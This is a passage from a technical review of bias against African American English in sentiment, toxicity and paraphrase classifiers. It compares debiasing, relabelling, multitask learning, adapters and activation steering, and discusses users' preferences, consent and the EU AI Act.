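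Many datasets provide even less information about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a survey of language technology research from 2018 to 2025, found that fewer than 35% of papers on social uses of language report whether annotators were native speakers, and other papers report it even less often. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that, across scientific fields, only 3.56% of papers that describe a dataset give a profile of the annotators. Even the term "native speaker" is too vague to show which dialect annotators speak, since it applies to both the GoEmotions raters from India and speakers of AAE.

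A data statement takes little effort to write, and the format is still developing. The Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) describes an earlier revision that drew on other researchers' experience. A statement can help developers notice that a dataset doesn't suit their users, but it doesn't correct the labels. Full details could also identify annotators when there are only three. Sandoval and colleagues' ethics board allowed them to publish demographic information only for the group as a whole.

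### Representative data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, a sentiment or paraphrase classifier for text is not high-risk in itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data such as faces and voices. A text classifier could still fall under the data requirements in Article 10 if it is part of a listed system, such as one that screens job applicants. The obligations for listed systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The postponement does not change the data requirements.

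Article 10 does not mention dialect, so it is unclear how much dialect text a dataset would need. It does tell developers to consider where people will use the system. A hiring tool for Dublin would therefore probably need Irish English more than AAE.

### Automatic debiasing and relabelling

Correcting a dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic methods. Zhou and colleagues tested several on the tweets in Founta's dataset, using a large version of RoBERTa as the toxicity classifier.

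One method trains two classifiers together. A dialect-only classifier receives just the estimated probability that a tweet is in AAE or another variety, while the main classifier receives the text. Because the dialect-only classifier already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, the main one is less likely to learn to rely on dialect. After training, the method discards the dialect-only classifier and uses only the main one.

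The other methods remove training examples that might teach a shortcut. AFLite discards tweets that very simple classifiers get right. DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in the correct label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data for each filtered set and compared the results with those from a random third.

They also tried correcting the labels. They gave the language model GPT-3 four examples of AAE translated into standard English and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to "not toxic". This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%.

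The table shows the F-score for toxicity and the false positive rate on AAE tweets. The last column comes from a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race. It shows how many percentage points more often the classifier flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors.

| Training data or method | F-score | False positives on AAE | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|
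| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| With dialect-only classifier | 92.3 | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5 | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Most of the automatic methods barely changed the false positive rate. Training on the hardest third of the examples lowered it by about three percentage points but left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Relabelling did best on both measures, cutting false positives by a quarter and the gap by almost a third.

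The automatic methods probably fell short because they discourage a model from using shortcuts to predict the labels but depend on those labels being right. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers developed these methods for tasks with one correct answer, where the misleading patterns were mostly accidents of data collection. If annotators mistake harmless AAE for abuse, discouraging the shortcut leaves the wrong labels in place.

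Relabelling uses GPT-3's translations of AAE tweets to change labels from toxic to non-toxic. In one relabelled tweet, the writer asks people to retweet "if you fuck with this", which GPT-3 rightly translated as "if you like this". But when three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with only 84% on average. If the other 16% were wrong, the procedure introduced about 150 errors in its 954 changes. The procedure also only removes toxic labels, and removing any 954 toxic labels from AAE tweets would probably make a classifier flag AAE less often. A comparison with 954 randomly chosen changes would show how much the translations contributed.

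The small drop in the F-score is hard to interpret, because a better model can score lower when test tweets are mislabelled. Zhou and colleagues treat the experiment as a demonstration and warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can produce toxic text itself. They recommend translations by people and labels from AAE speakers.

Relabelling sentiment this way would be riskier. A translator can soften an annoyed tweet until it reads as neutral, and the procedure would then replace a correct label with a wrong one.

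### Training on dialect text or dialect labels

Adding artificial AAE to the training data avoids relabelling, because each rewritten text keeps the label of its SAE original. In VALUE, training RoBERTa jointly on both versions recovered some of the accuracy it had lost on AAE question pairs, though the same rewriting rules produced both the test and training data.

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, instead taught a classifier to recognise AAE as a second task, hoping it would learn to tell signs of dialect from signs of offence. Their data were about 45,000 online posts with five labels, including whether a post is offensive, whether it is lewd and whether it targets a group. The posts had no dialect labels, so the researchers trained a separate program on TwitterAAE to add them.

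The classifier has a shared part that processes the text and a small separate output for each task. Training alternates between the tasks, and each task adjusts the shared part. When the classifier is in use, only the output for the label of interest is needed, so nobody has to supply the author's dialect. The table gives the results for offensiveness, with scores for other posts first and AAE posts second.

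| What the classifier learned | Average F-score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.854 / 0.787 | 19.0% / 37.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 0.851 / 0.808 | 19.3% / 35.4% |
| All five labels | 0.860 / 0.816 | 18.1% / 33.1% |
| All five labels and dialect | 0.856 / 0.806 | 18.9% / 35.3% |

Teaching the classifier dialect along with offensiveness narrowed both gaps slightly. But the classifier that learned all five labels without dialect did best on both kinds of post, and adding dialect to it made the results worse. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning related labels together. Results for the other labels were mixed. For example, adding dialect to lewdness alone lowered the AAE score on lewdness from 0.842 to 0.836, while adding it to all five labels raised the score from 0.840 to 0.846.

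Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have mistaken AAE for offence. If so, recognising AAE better could help the classifier reproduce the mistake. The automatic dialect labels add uncertainty, since the researchers used them both to train the classifier and to sort the test posts. Even the best classifier in the table wrongly flagged a third of the inoffensive AAE posts.

### Translating the input and adding adapters

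Developers who can't retrain a model can translate AAE into SAE before the model processes it. This would fix some errors completely, such as VADER's mistakes on sentences with "ain't never". But translation can also introduce errors that the classifier can't correct. If the translator mistranslates "She BEEN married", for example, the paraphrase classifier's input may no longer show that she is still married. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds that this approach requires an extra model and erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it.

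An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. LoRA, a common type, adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers to a large one:

new table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, A and B together contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources, and a developer can switch the adapter off for SAE text to protect accuracy on it. But switching it on and off automatically requires a dialect classifier, which will sometimes misidentify the dialect. An adapter trained on mislabelled AAE will also learn the labelling errors.

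### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's hidden states while it reads a text, without any training. The researchers behind the REAL-AAE audit applied it to six open models, in three steps:

1. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAE tweets and SAE translations through the model. At each layer (one stage of the model's calculation), they subtracted the hidden state for the SAE version from the one for the AAE version. The average difference, scaled to a length of 1, is that layer's dialect direction.
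2. They looked for the layers that most affect the model's preference between AAE and SAE. Using 1,200 sentences, they added random noise to the model's representation of AAE words, then restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to restore the preference for an AAE continuation.
3. When the model reads a new text, they add the dialect direction to its hidden states in those four layers.

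The last step uses the formula

h′ = h + β × w × v

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the layer's dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the total effect in step 2, and β sets the overall strength. For example, if restoring the four layers had effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, steering would shift the hidden state in the first of these layers by 0.2. The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested the result on another 2,000.

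The table shows how often each model gave the same sentiment label to both versions of a tweet (DGI). For comparison, the researchers also trained a LoRA adapter to continue AAE text in AAE and SAE text in SAE.

| Model | Original DGI | With LoRA | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
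| Gemma 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Steering raised DGI in all six models and did better than LoRA in each. Phi-4 changed its label for 26% of the tweets before steering and 14% after. Llama improved by slightly more but still gave different labels to over a third of the pairs.

These results show that the labels became more consistent, not that they became more accurate. The calculation makes this distinction important. Steering adds the same vector to AAE and SAE text, so the addition itself leaves the difference between their hidden states unchanged:

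(h_AAE + βwv) − (h_SAE + βwv) = h_AAE − h_SAE

Any gain in agreement must come from how later layers respond. It may mean that the model relies less on dialect, or just that its labels have become less varied. The researchers chose the layers by their effect on continuations, not on sentiment, so there is no particular reason to expect better sentiment labels. Comparing the labels before and after steering with those of AAE speakers would show whether steering improves them.

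The dialect direction probably also captures informality, because the language model that produced the SAE versions tends to tidy up spelling and tone. And steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

The evidence that steering changes what models write is stronger. When Phi-4 had to choose a continuation for an AAE text, it chose the AAE option 58.3% of the time with steering and 39.3% without it. Three AAE speakers compared original and steered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8%. They also judged the steered text to be exaggerated less often (5.1% against 35.2%). All three were members of the research team, so independent judges would make the result more convincing.

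### What Black users want

Making a model write more AAE is an improvement only if AAE speakers want that. For *Should AI Mimic People*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing software. Each participant spent three minutes writing gossip as if texting a best friend, then looked at Google Docs' suggested corrections. ChatGPT then continued the story in what was supposed to be the same style.

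Participants found it hurtful and alienating when software failed to recognise familiar names and expressions. One said of autocorrect that "it wasn't built for us". They disagreed about software imitating AAE. Two thought that software that could converse in it would be more inclusive, while another compared ChatGPT's attempt to films from the 1970s and called it "almost disrespectful". The sample was small and recruited largely through the lead author's networks, so it can't show how common each view is.

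Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven uses of language models, such as customer service, email and text messages. For each use, respondents could choose SAE, AAE, a switch between the two, automatic detection of the user's variety, or no preference. Most preferred either SAE or a switch. SAE was especially popular for email, while automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages.

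People reacted less favourably to a model that actually wrote in AAE. In the experiment for *Not Like Us, Hunty*, the 498 AAE speakers watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They received suggestions in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other, which they could accept or reject. They relied more on the SAE suggestions, and trusted and preferred the model that gave them. *Finding A Voice* (2025) likewise reports that AAE speakers did not rate text chatbots higher for using AAE, though they preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. These results are compatible with the survey, because the participants in the experiment had not chosen AAE and the task was factual.

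None of these studies covered people's views of sentiment or paraphrase classifiers. Their clearest implication is that understanding AAE and writing it are separate goals. A developer can try to make a model label AAE accurately without making it answer in AAE, and can let users choose the variety.

### Imitation and caricature

Some participants' fear of caricature is justified. Sandoval and colleagues had language models continue real interviews and tweets in AAE, and Black Americans rated the results from −2 to 2. On average, they did not find most of the models' text mocking. But Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for sounding like mockery, compared with −0.79 for the human originals. GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, far above the speakers' own 0.18, which suggests the model may have overdone the dialect.

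Artificial AAE in the training data can teach a sentiment classifier an exaggerated version of the dialect and leave it unprepared for what people really write, even though the classifier outputs only a label and can't caricature anyone directly. Text by AAE speakers avoids this problem, but it costs more and raises questions of consent.

### Consent and surveillance

Deas and colleagues warn that adding more AAE to training corpora without the community's consent could increase privacy risks. Much existing research already relies on tweets whose authors never agreed to take part. The makers of REAL-AAE removed usernames and links, but people can still identify a tweet's author from its wording. Dataset makers could instead pay AAE speakers to contribute text, as Lin and colleagues did for reasoning problems. People may write less naturally when they know researchers will read the result,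 so paid text can't fully replace everyday writing.

Better classifiers could make it easier for employers or the police to monitor speakers of African American English, and dialect classifiers make it possible to single them out. Leaving the errors in place would protect them poorly, because a system that wrongly reports anger can also harm the people it monitors. Limits on who may use such systems, and for what, would address the danger more directly. Developers can also reduce it by choosing repairs, such as better labels, that don't identify anyone's dialect when the system is in use.

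### Accuracy on SAE

Some repairs slightly reduce accuracy on SAE or on text in general. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, relabelling lowered the overall F-score by 0.7 points, though mislabelled test tweets may account for some of that. In Spliethöver and colleagues' experiment, learning dialect alongside offensiveness lowered the score on non-AAE posts by only 0.003, and learning all five labels raised the score on both AAE and non-AAE posts.

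Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 5% on SAE for five of the six models but by 19.4% for Phi-3. Phi-3 also had the smallest gain in DGI, so steering it may not be worthwhile. On general tests of knowledge and mathematics, steering changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is within sampling error. None of these figures measures the accuracy of sentiment labels on SAE, so a developer would have to check that before using a steered model.
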